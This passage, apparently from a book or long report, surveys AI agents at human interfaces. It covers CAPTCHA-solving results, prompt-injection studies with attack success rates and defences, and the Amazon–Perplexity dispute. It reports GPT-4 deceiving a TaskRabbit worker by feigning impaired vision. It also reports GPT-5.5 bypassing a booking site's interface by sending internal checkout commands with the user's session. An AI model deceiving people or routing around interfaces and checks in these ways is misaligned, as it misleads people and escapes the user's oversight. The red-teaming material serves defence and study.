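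For a single action, a person is often cheaper than a robot. Even with the better tools, Astra's attempts to stand up three bottles cost an average of $12.72 and typically took four minutes. An employee paid $40 an hour earns $2.67 in four minutes, and would need only a few seconds for the task. If nobody is on site, an agent with a budget and a messaging account could hire someone to go there.

An agent that relies on a worker to operate the controls depends on his cooperation. He may turn the wrong wheel, report a job he hasn't done, or ask why the valve should be closed. A photograph of the gauge can help the agent detect a mistake or a false report, provided it can read a dial. If the worker asks for a reason, the agent has to give one that satisfies him, and he can still refuse.

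### One valve in three stations

Imagine three pumping stations with the same valve on the same size of pipe. At the first, a motor turns the valve, and the operator can open the station's control screen (HMI) from the company's network. The second has the same motor and screen, but its computer isn't connected to anything outside the building. The third has a dial gauge and a handwheel. The water company asks an agent at its head office to raise the pressure to 4 bar at all three.

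| Station | How the agent gets the pressure | How it moves the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Networked screen | Reads the HMI | Clicks "Open" on the HMI |
| Isolated screen | Needs a person or equipment on site to pass on the reading | Needs a person or equipment on site to enter the command |
| Handwheel | Needs a person or camera at the gauge | Needs a person, a robot or a new motor at the valve |

At the first station, the agent needs an account with permission to operate the valve, enough skill with the screen, and knowledge of how quickly the pressure responds. Apart from that knowledge of the pressure, it needs only skills that are also used in office work.

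At the second, the same agent can do nothing from head office. An employee could read out the figures and enter the commands. The company could also install a device like HIDAgent, with a model running on a computer in the room. If the company used a model at head office instead, it would have to connect the device to a network, and the screen would no longer be isolated.

Only the third station requires hands. Suppose its valve takes 30 full turns and a robot has to take a new grip after each half turn, for 60 grips in all. At one decision per grip and 18.56 seconds per decision, the robot would spend nearly 19 minutes waiting for the model, and the wheel might still be too stiff for it. A strong employee would finish much sooner. The company could also fit a motor and connect it to the network, and the agent could then operate this valve as it does the first one, without learning anything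 new.

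## Tests and log-ins meant to keep machines out

The agent can operate the first pumping station without hands, but it needs an account. Suppose the log-in page asks the user to type a distorted word and then a name and password, and a water company rule allows only certified operators to move valves. The word tests an ability, the password checks identity, and the rule concerns permission. An agent that can read the word may have no account. A thief with a stolen password can log in but would break the rule by moving a valve. If a certified operator lets an agent use her account, people could reasonably disagree about whether she has broken the rule.

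Better models help only with distorted-word puzzles, not with log-ins. There is strong evidence that agents now pass such puzzles, but it is little help in judging whether they can or should get past a log-in.

### A puzzle based on an unsolved problem

In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT replied with a program of their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

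*CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), gave CAPTCHAs their formal definition, which calls for a program that generates and grades tests. At least a fraction $\alpha$ of people must pass with a probability above $\beta$, and anyone with a program that passes with a probability above $\eta$ must be able to use it to solve a hard problem in AI. A problem is hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution is difficult to find. The definition can't guarantee that no program could ever pass, because the human brain passes and, on a mechanistic view, is itself a program.

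The attacker may know everything about how the test works except the random choices behind each puzzle. A test that relied on a secret book of questions would therefore not qualify, since someone who obtained the book could pass without advancing AI. This requirement supports what von Ahn and colleagues call a win-win situation, in which either the test works and websites can tell people from programs, or a program passes it and somebody has solved a useful AI problem.

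They also suggested repeating a test that programs sometimes pass. If a program solves one puzzle in ten, a site can require two in a row, and the program gets through only 1% of the time. People who solve 95% of the puzzles still get through 90% of the time. But the site needs more puzzles as programs catch up. If programs solve 85% and people 95%, it would need roughly 200 puzzles per visitor to admit 99% of the people and only 1% of the programs. Once programs do better than people, adding puzzles increases the programs' advantage.

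Even a perfect CAPTCHA would not have made Slashdot's poll fair. A student could still have voted fifty times by hand, because a CAPTCHA tests whether a voter is human but doesn't identify the voter.

### What programs pass now

The best-studied CAPTCHA is reCAPTCHA v2, the Google service behind the "I'm not a robot" box. Visitors with a doubtful risk score have to solve a picture puzzle, such as selecting every picture that contains a fire hydrant. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reports solving 100% of these puzzles, compared with 68% to 71% for earlier programs.

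The 100% figure means the program eventually got through. It typically needed about ten puzzles to pass once, and its picture classifier named the right object 82.4% of the time. The researchers gave up on one series of attempts after about 200 puzzles, so the 100% can't cover everything they tried. Still, they found no significant difference between the number of puzzles people and the program had to solve.

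The win-win argument is only partly right here. Plesner and colleagues broke the CAPTCHA by adapting a publicly available object-recognition model, so the advance in AI came before the break, not as a result of it. They also mention a suspicion that people's answers to the traffic pictures have helped to train self-driving cars.

Unlike a program built for one kind of puzzle, a general agent meets puzzles in the middle of other tasks. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested general agents on 20 interactive types, such as sliding a piece into place or clicking icons in order. It left out distorted words and simple picture grids because ordinary recognition programs can solve them. People passed 93.3% of the time, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, passed 40%. Each agent tried each type once, so the agents' pass rates rest on few attempts.

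By February 2026, much of the same team considered the older puzzles obsolete. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that leading models solved an animal-selection puzzle every time and 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two cells to complete a row. According to the team, the models succeed because such puzzles break down into small steps, and an agent can check each step before taking the next.

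They then designed 27 new types of puzzle that depend on motion, shadows, folding and dragging. People solved 98.8% of these, in about half a minute each, while the best agent, using GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. Its scores for each type are multiples of 20%, so it probably attempted the smaller set of 135 puzzles, with five of each type, and solved eight. This cost $3,122, or about $390 per solved puzzle.

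This gap is real, but part of it comes from how the puzzles were chosen. The researchers kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, solved less than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%. A test built from puzzles that one model mostly failed will look hard for similar models. The tested models are also several releases old, and later ones may well avoid some of the failures, such as when one agent pressed "Submit" on a jigsaw without dragging any pieces.

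### Checking how the visitor solved it

A site can also check how a visitor reached the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated versions of ten CAPTCHA types. In one condition, a correct answer counted only if the model's recorded clicks and drags fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle.

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
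|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The last two columns cover only five and eight of the ten types, but that doesn't explain the drop, since Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% on the same eight types without the process check. All four models typed distorted words perfectly on both the clean and cluttered pages, so the oldest form of the test no longer keeps them out.

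Song and colleagues conclude that agents are not yet ready to stand in for people at such barriers. This may overstate how well the barriers work. An agent's drag action often specifies only a start and an end position, so some failures may come from the harness, which a developer can change without a better model. There are also no human scores for comparison. If a process check rejects a fair number of people, such as those who use a keyboard instead of a mouse, it would hardly be practical for a website to use it.

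Tests on simulated puzzles don't show how agents would do against a live service. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, ran 500 sessions on real reCAPTCHA puzzles, using free models on an ordinary laptop. Their program got through in 92.6% of the sessions, even though the models had solved only 58% of one kind of puzzle and 43.5% of the other in separate tests. The sessions used fresh browsers with no history and no Google account, so a trusted account couldn't have helped.

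Retries probably account for much of the difference, as they do when an agent misses a click. The repetition proposed in 2003 requires every answer to be right, but a live service has to let people try again after a mistake. A program that solves half the puzzles has a 6% chance of solving four in a row and a 94% chance of solving at least one of the four. This calculation is simplified, since reCAPTCHA sometimes requires several correct answers, but it shows how a program that often fails individual puzzles can still get through reliably.

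### What GPT-4 did with a hired worker

A program can also get past a CAPTCHA by finding a person to solve it. In March 2023 many people heard that GPT-4 had done this and lied to the person. The claim came from a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that examined an early version of the model for OpenAI before its release.

Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023) reproduces part of the exchange. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for small jobs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot that couldn't solve the CAPTCHA. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then pretended to have impaired vision.

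The idea of hiring someone came from the model's prompt. According to the record that the Alignment Research Center published, the prompt set the hiring as the task, supplied a TaskRabbit log-in, and included the statement that the model can't complete CAPTCHAs because it can't process images or audio. The blogger thinkingaides complains in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* that most people know only sensational accounts of the episode, which leave out this preparation.

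The complaint is fair about the hiring, but the model's written reasoning still shows the deception. The test showed that a 2023 model, given an account and a goal, would mislead a person who asked what it was. It did not show that a model would decide by itself to recruit people, or how often one would lie in that position.

The lie hardly affects whether the CAPTCHA works. A worker who knew whom he was helping could have solved the puzzle just as well, and the test cannot detect whom a human solver is working for.

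### Reputation, devices and signatures

Websites had begun to rely less on puzzles well before general agents could solve them. Sivakorn and Gottlieb note that even simple puzzles put off a significant share of legitimate users. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle. It observes behaviour in the background and scores each visitor from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human), and each site chooses its own threshold.

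A higher threshold stops more programs but also more people. In a hypothetical case, a site has 500 human visitors and 500 programs. A low threshold stops 400 of the programs and 10 of the people, while a higher one stops 480 programs and 75 people. Some people are more likely to be blocked than others. Plesner and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v2 relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, and they warn that people without a convincing history may be locked out of vital services. Sites therefore often give visitors they are unsure about a picture puzzle, a kind of test that programs have learned to pass.

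The score can also err in the opposite direction, by letting through a computer-use agent that works in its user's own browser with her genuine cookies, history and account. Behaviour during the visit may still reveal the agent, for example through long pauses while the model decides on each click, but careful elderly customers also pause.

Some sites also check the device. In device attestation, a security chip in a phone or computer signs a statement that the hardware is genuine and the system software is unmodified. This makes it harder to run a thousand simulated phones on one server, but it doesn't show who is pressing the keys. Bigham's plug-in device from the last section, which poses as a keyboard, doesn't change the target machine's software, so the machine could still pass the check.

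Signed agent identity is meant for agents whose developers are willing to identify them, unlike the checks above, which are designed to catch programs that hide that they are automated. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site uses the public key to confirm that the request came from that developer's system and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.

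| Check | What a pass tells the site | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Somebody or something can solve it | Who it is, and for whom they work |
| Behaviour score | The visit resembles those of ordinary users | Whether an agent is using a real person's browser |
| Password | The visitor has the account's password | Whether the owner, a helper or a thief typed it |
| Device attestation | The device and its system software are genuine | Who or what is operating it |
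| Signed agent identity | Which developer's agent sent the request | Whether the user wanted this particular action |

A signature lets a site set rules for each developer, such as allowing an agent to read product pages but not to place orders. It also makes the agent easy to block, so developers have a good reason to sign only if sites treat signed agents better than anonymous ones. Site operators who don't want agents have little reason to do that.

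### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this in court. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site.

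Amazon also complained that Perplexity had disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to Amazon, as reported in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the two companies had agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and Perplexity later brought it back using the disguised agent.

Amazon argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's consent as well as the customer's for its agent to use the shop. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a protected computer without authorisation, and California has a similar law. Nobody doubted that the agent was technically able to use the shop or that the customers' passwords were real.

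In March 2026, a federal judge in California agreed that Amazon had "strong evidence" and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order the same month. *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) reports that in April Amazon urged the court to uphold the injunction and called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law.

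On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the agent works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' description of the assistant, which takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next move. The judges held that because the assistant acts at the user's direction, it is the customer's tool, and the customer accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law. The court also said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

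The court left this ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues in the lower court, where Amazon can argue its case again.

The court that lifted an order against Perplexity considered two laws at a preliminary stage, and *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the judges decided "on the facts presented". Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the court did by concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to let in Perplexity's agent, Comet, which Amazon may still try to detect and block.

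### The customer's helper and the shopkeeper's door

The case for letting customers delegate their shopping is strong. A customer may ask her son to order for her, and a blind customer may use a screen reader, which, like an AI agent, doesn't view advertisements. If Amazon could make it a computer crime to use one piece of software in place of another, it would have great power over how people use their own accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

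Amazon also has interests beyond advertising. A shop has to deal with mistaken orders, returns and stolen accounts, and an unfamiliar program that logs in and starts buying things looks much like a thief. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* lists privacy weaknesses and a worse shopping experience among Amazon's complaints. Unlike the son who orders for his mother, an agent can also send pictures of the customer's account to a company that Amazon has no agreement with.

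The tool argument is strongest when the customer asks for one particular item and watches the agent buy it, and it weakens as she directs less. If she tells an agent to keep the house stocked with coffee and it shops for a year without her, she sets only the goal, while Perplexity's servers determine the shop, the brand and every click. The August ruling doesn't settle a case like that. One sensible compromise would let customers delegate but require the agent to identify itself, which would address Amazon's complaint about disguise. That would also make Comet easier to block, so Perplexity would probably want some assurance against blocking first.

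### Giving the keyboard back

Developers can avoid part of this dispute by having the agent stop at the barrier. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, asked its user to take over at log-ins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. On the reimbursement portal, such a hand-over would go like this:

1. The agent reaches the log-in page, stops and notifies the employee.
2. The harness stops sending screenshots to the model.
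3. The employee types her password and the code from her phone.
4. She hands control back, and the agent fills in the claim.

The password never enters the model's record, and a person has passed the site's test meant to keep machines out. For a purchase, the agent can stop again before placing the completed order, so that the customer sees the item and the price.

But the hand-over covers only the log-in itself. The browser then stays logged in, and everything the agent does afterwards happens under the employee's name and with her permissions. The site has good evidence that she was there when the session began, but no evidence of who pressed "Submit" ten minutes later. Hand-overs also cause delays, because an agent that reaches a log-in page at midnight will wait until morning. This gives users a reason to store their passwords with the agent, and developers a reason to let them.

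Whether an agent stops to ask the user can depend as much on its instructions as on the model. *Qwen-CUA* gives its agent an action for asking the user, but an agent can have that action and never use it. *TuringSpace* (2026), a CAPTCHA test that includes Google's Gemini 4 Argon, tells the Gemini models that the user has authorised them to solve the puzzles and that they should not stop to ask for confirmation. The instruction makes sense in a test of ability, where an agent that declined would look like one that couldn't solve the puzzle. A website receives the same correct answer whether or not a user gave permission, and has no way to check.

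## Hostile instructions on the screen

An agent can mistake text on a web page for instructions from its user. The model receives the employee's request to claim a taxi fare as input, along with every page the agent opens, and chooses its next action based on both. Developers label the parts and train models to give the user's words more weight, but this learned tendency can fail. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness to language models' inability to reliably distinguish a user's instructions from untrusted data.

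Human interfaces make the problem worse because one screen often mixes text from many authors. A shop's page may combine the retailer's menus, a seller's description, customers' reviews and an advertiser's banner, and an inbox shows messages from anyone who knows the address. An API can also return a stranger's text, but usually in a named field, such as "review". The agent can also do more on a screen. Anthropic points out that an attacker who gains influence over a browser agent can exploit its ability to open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. A service can check an API call before acting on it, but Zhu and Cai observe that an injection can redirect a general mouse-and-keyboard interface.

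An agent can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction on the screen, since it needs some of them to do its task. The taxi claim went through because the agent followed the instruction in an error message to use another date format.

### Orders, lies and break-ins

In prompt injection, an outsider places text or images where an agent will read them, so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions instead of its user's. The browser, the website and the harness may all work as their developers intended during the attack, whereas breaking into software usually means exploiting a fault in the code, which a developer can fix.

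Fraud against a person usually works by creating a false belief, such as that an invoice is real. Agents can be deceived in the same way, and *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) examines such social engineering of web agents. But an agent can also pay a fake invoice because a comment on a page told it to, in which case it has obeyed a stranger rather than mistaken the invoice for a real one. Attackers can combine deception with instructions by giving a false reason for the order.

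An attacker who controls a whole website may not need prompt injection. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page and can collect visitors' credit card numbers without hijacking an agent. Prompt injection matters most on legitimate websites where strangers can post.

### From a comment to a click

Suppose the firm's travel rules are on a page where staff can leave comments. A colleague who is running a cake sale adds a comment for AI assistants. It asks them to "like" his announcement and presents this as part of filing an expense claim. The employee then asks her agent to claim a taxi fare:

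1. The agent opens the travel rules to check which category covers taxis.
2. The harness sends the model a screenshot with the rules at the top and the comment underneath.
3. The model mistakes the comment for part of the procedure and adds a step to its plan.
4. The agent opens the announcement and clicks "Like" from the employee's account.
5. It goes back to the form, files the claim correctly and reports the claim number.

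The employee has what she asked for, so she has no reason to look for a problem. This prank is harmless, but a similar comment could have led the agent to change the bank account that receives her reimbursements.

Tests of prompt injection define a successful attack differently. In some tests, an agent counts as hijacked once it starts following the injected instructions, while in others it must complete the attacker's task, so hijacking rates for the same agent can differ widely.

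### Pop-ups in 2024

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added fake pop-ups to what agents saw during 50 easy OSWorld tasks and 72 easy website tasks. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. The share of tasks they completed fell from roughly 35% to 18% across the set-ups.

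The attacker had an unusual advantage because the pop-up's headline summarised the user's request, which a real advertiser wouldn't normally know. When a model had to guess the request from the rest of the screen, the click rate fell by 61%. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, or labelling them as advertisements, reduced clicks by no more than a quarter on average. The researchers discarded the clicks, so they had no consequences.

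The pop-up normally gave the exact coordinates to click, and GPT-4-Turbo, working from screenshots, clicked it in 93.3% of steps. When the pop-up had only the word "here" in place of coordinates, the rate dropped to 11.3%, because the model had trouble working out where to click. Models have since become far better at finding controls, so this weakness probably no longer protects them.

### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

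Evtimov and colleagues limited the attacker to what an ordinary member of a website can do. On working copies of a code-sharing site and a forum, the attacker could post text but couldn't change the layout or create pop-ups. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and changing their email address. Depending on the model and harness, agents began the attacker's task 16% to 86% of the time and achieved its goal 0% to 17% of the time. The researchers warned that more capable agents might become more vulnerable without better defences.

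Liao and colleagues connected similar websites to a full Ubuntu desktop, so a forum comment could lead an agent to damage files on the user's computer. They combined nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software using instructions found online, with 24 attacker goals and four variations in wording, for 864 cases. Each case began on the page with the injection. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. A program checked whether the agent had reached the attacker's goal, and GPT-4o judged whether it had tried to.

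| Agent | Tried to carry out the attack | Reached the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, user stops every attack it asks about | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The goal of some attacks was to send the user's private files to a stranger, which takes several steps. In the chat application, GPT-4o tried to do this in every case and succeeded in 30%, failing in the rest only because it lacked the skill.

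The team then took 50 of the most successful cases and made agents find the page with the injection themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out 50% of the attacks. It never reached the page in 15 cases, and in seven it attempted the attack but couldn't finish it. Claude Opus 4.5, which is much better at using computers, rarely had either problem and carried out 83%, as Evtimov and colleagues had feared. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the injection in 25 cases and carried out the attack in the other 25, which brought the rate back down to 50%.

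These rates exaggerate the danger of ordinary browsing because the team chose the 50 cases for how well the attacks had worked before. The tasks also required the agent to follow a stranger's instructions, such as how to install a program, and an attack can be hard to tell from one more installation step. But people do ask agents for this kind of help. Liao and colleagues found that more specific instructions from the user could make attacks less successful.

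### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker who fails can try again with different wording. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models. To count as a success, an attempt had to cause a harmful action and meet rules about concealing it. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

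The security firm Gray Swan, which ran the competition, also has its own tests of models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older test, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives them from a newer one. VentureBeat reports figures from the Opus 4.6 system card for an agent operating a graphical interface.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
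|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
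| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | Anthropic |

Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. A good score with code is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle screens, and the newer Gray Swan test mixes code and screens.

Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, that figure would be 99%. Attacks seem to fail almost every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others, much as an agent's missed clicks cluster on certain icons.

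The newer Gray Swan test uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", since a model may resist familiar attacks but not new ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded at most 4% of the time against each of seven models. When the attacker got up to 64 attempts per task and could revise the injection in response to the agent, the success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

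Many of those attacks only changed the agent's answer. When the attacker's goal was to change something in the application, the rate was 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5. An altered answer can still do damage if the user acts on it, but the user can question it first.

Attackers can also ask for something close to what the user wants. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tests this on agents that use tools instead of screens. On one set of tasks, fixed attacker goals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8% of the time, while incorrect goals close to the user's task succeeded 13.7% of the time, or 32.4% with three attempts. For Opus 5, the single-attempt rate rose from 0.7% to 3.4%. On the reimbursement portal, such an injection might give the wrong account code for taxis, which looks much more like part of the job than a request to delete a project.

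### Rates for the developers' own products

Safeguards in the software around a model can make these attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. It reports that 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

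A later VentureBeat report gives an attack success rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8's browser agent before safeguards, in a test with 129 environments. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is for Anthropic's own software, so part of the improvement probably comes from safeguards.

OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in outside content, up from 96.23%. The older figure matches the one for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which notes that such percentages don't measure the chance of a real breach. OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so a new kind of attacker might succeed more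 often.

These numbers mean little without the tests that produced them. For Opus 4.5 alone, the published rates include 1.4% in a protected browser, 4.7% for one strong attack, 63% for a hundred such attacks, and 83% on cases selected by Liao and colleagues.

### A 1% rate over a year of pages

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against Anthropic's browser extension as a meaningful risk. If each hostile page has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ such pages succeeds is

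$$P(n) = 1 - 0.99^n$$

This comes to 10% for 10 hostile pages, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100.

The risk also depends on how often an agent reads a hostile page. Suppose an employee's agent reads 200 pages a day for 250 working days a year, and one page in a thousand contains an injection. The agent then reads 50 hostile pages a year. If each injection has a 1% chance of succeeding, the agent has a 39% chance of following at least one. At 0.2%, the success rate for Opus 5 on a single attempt, that chance falls to about 10%.

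A firm with a thousand such employees should expect about 500 successful attacks a year if 1% of attacks succeed and 100 if 0.2% do. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the totals change in proportion to it.

The attacks would probably come in bursts. The firm might have little trouble for several years and then have hundreds of agents hijacked in one afternoon. If the whole firm uses the same model, an injection that works on one agent is likely to work on many others, and Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

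### What each defence costs

Training is the most convenient defence for users, because it adds no prompts or delays. Developers repeatedly attack a model and reward it for staying with the user's task. But the model still has to act on error messages and installation guides, and telling these from an attack takes judgement. Liao and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to put trusted instructions first. It still followed malicious instructions in about half of their high-risk tasks.

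Filters inspect a page before the agent acts on it. Among the variants of two such filters, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, the best detected only 30% of the injections in the same tests. *WAInjectBench* (2025) presents the first benchmark study to compare filters for web agents systematically.

Even a good filter raises many false alarms, because harmless pages are far more common than hostile ones. Suppose a filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. Over the employee's 50,000 pages a year, it would stop 45 of the 50 attacks and interrupt her work about 500 times on harmless pages.

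Developers can also mark untrusted text or separate it from the rest of the input. Microsoft's spotlighting does this, though how the agent handles that text still depends on the model. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any page, so the colleague's comment could not add a visit to the cake sale.

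Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent less flexible. It might not close an unexpected pop-up or switch date formats, and it would start to fail in the same ways as the old scripts. Agents became better than scripts because they look at the screen before every action, but this also lets strangers influence them. A fixed plan also doesn't protect against false data, because an agent that plans to copy an account code from the page will copy whatever code is there.

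Limited permissions reduce the damage when other defenses fail. Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions, since an attacker can then make the model send the data out. An agent that can read email but not send it is much safer, but less useful. Permissions are easier to limit through an API, where a firm can allow "create claim" and nothing else. On a screen, an agent logged in as an employee can usually press any button the employee can. *Prismata* (2026) proposes a way to confine injections that cross from one website to another.

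The agent can also ask the user to confirm important actions, as Operator did. Operator's figure in the table is 7.6% with a perfectly attentive user and 30.9% with one who approves everything. Real users will fall between the two, probably closer to 30.9% when they have already answered many requests that day.

A cautious agent may also look secure because it does little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions whose details were unclear. The researchers had to tell it not to ask for clarification before they could test its resistance properly.

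Software can review actions in place of the user. OpenAI does this with Astra, but acknowledges that its extra safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT the user may then have to review the action, while a task running through the API stops.

### Managing the risk or closing the hole

Developers treat prompt injection as a risk to manage with several imperfect defences. In some products, Anthropic uses one filter for incoming content and another for the agent's actions, so an attack has to get past both. If each filter missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get through. But the same disguise might fool both filters, in which case closer to 10% would get through. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that the problem may never be fully solved.

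Many researchers doubt that anyone can fully fix prompt injection while instructions and data share a channel. Databases once had a comparable weakness, because websites pasted visitors' text into database commands. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model reads instructions and data together, and an agent is useful largely because the text it reads can change what it does next. The security researcher Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that prevention is impossible in the general case, but that blocking specific cases is getting much better.

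Both views fit the evidence. Attackers who could revise their injections eventually beat every model in *BrowseSafe++*, but they had much less success against Sonnet 5 than against weaker models, and the test did not include Opus 5 or Astra. How low the failure rate has to be depends on what the agent can do. A rate of 0.2% may be acceptable for taxi claims, since the firm can correct a wrong one. It would be much harder to accept for an agent that reads outside email and can open the valves at a pumping station.

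## Whether a human-only interface is a safeguard

A water company that worries about agents opening its valves might decide to give its control system no API. Operators would keep their screens, and no program would have a documented way to send a command. The missing API, which made software hard for AI to use, would then become a defence. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Without an API, anyone who wants to change the system has to go through its human interface.
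2. An AI system can't operate that interface, or can't do so without somebody noticing.
3. So leaving out the API protects the system from AI.

A human-only interface offers some protection. Not having an API avoids the risk of flaws in its code or misuse of stolen keys. Agents also used to be too clumsy with screens to do much good or harm through them, but they get better with every new model, and the screen was rarely the only way into a system.

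### Behind the page

The reimbursement portal has no API, but its web page still has to send claims to the server. When the employee presses "Submit", her browser sends a message with the amount, date and category to an address on the server. The browser also attaches a session token, a long random string that the server issued when she logged in, so that she doesn't have to type her password for every message. The server checks the token, but it usually can't distinguish a message produced by a click on the button from one written by a program in the same browser.

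GPT-5.5 took such a route in the hotel booking task with the drifting advertisement. The user wanted the agent to select a particular suite and planned to fill in her personal details herself. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agent had trouble with the advertisement and with buttons that didn't respond. It sent the site's internal checkout command using the user's session, then reached the last page through a web address it had written itself, containing the room, dates and price. The attempt got full marks.

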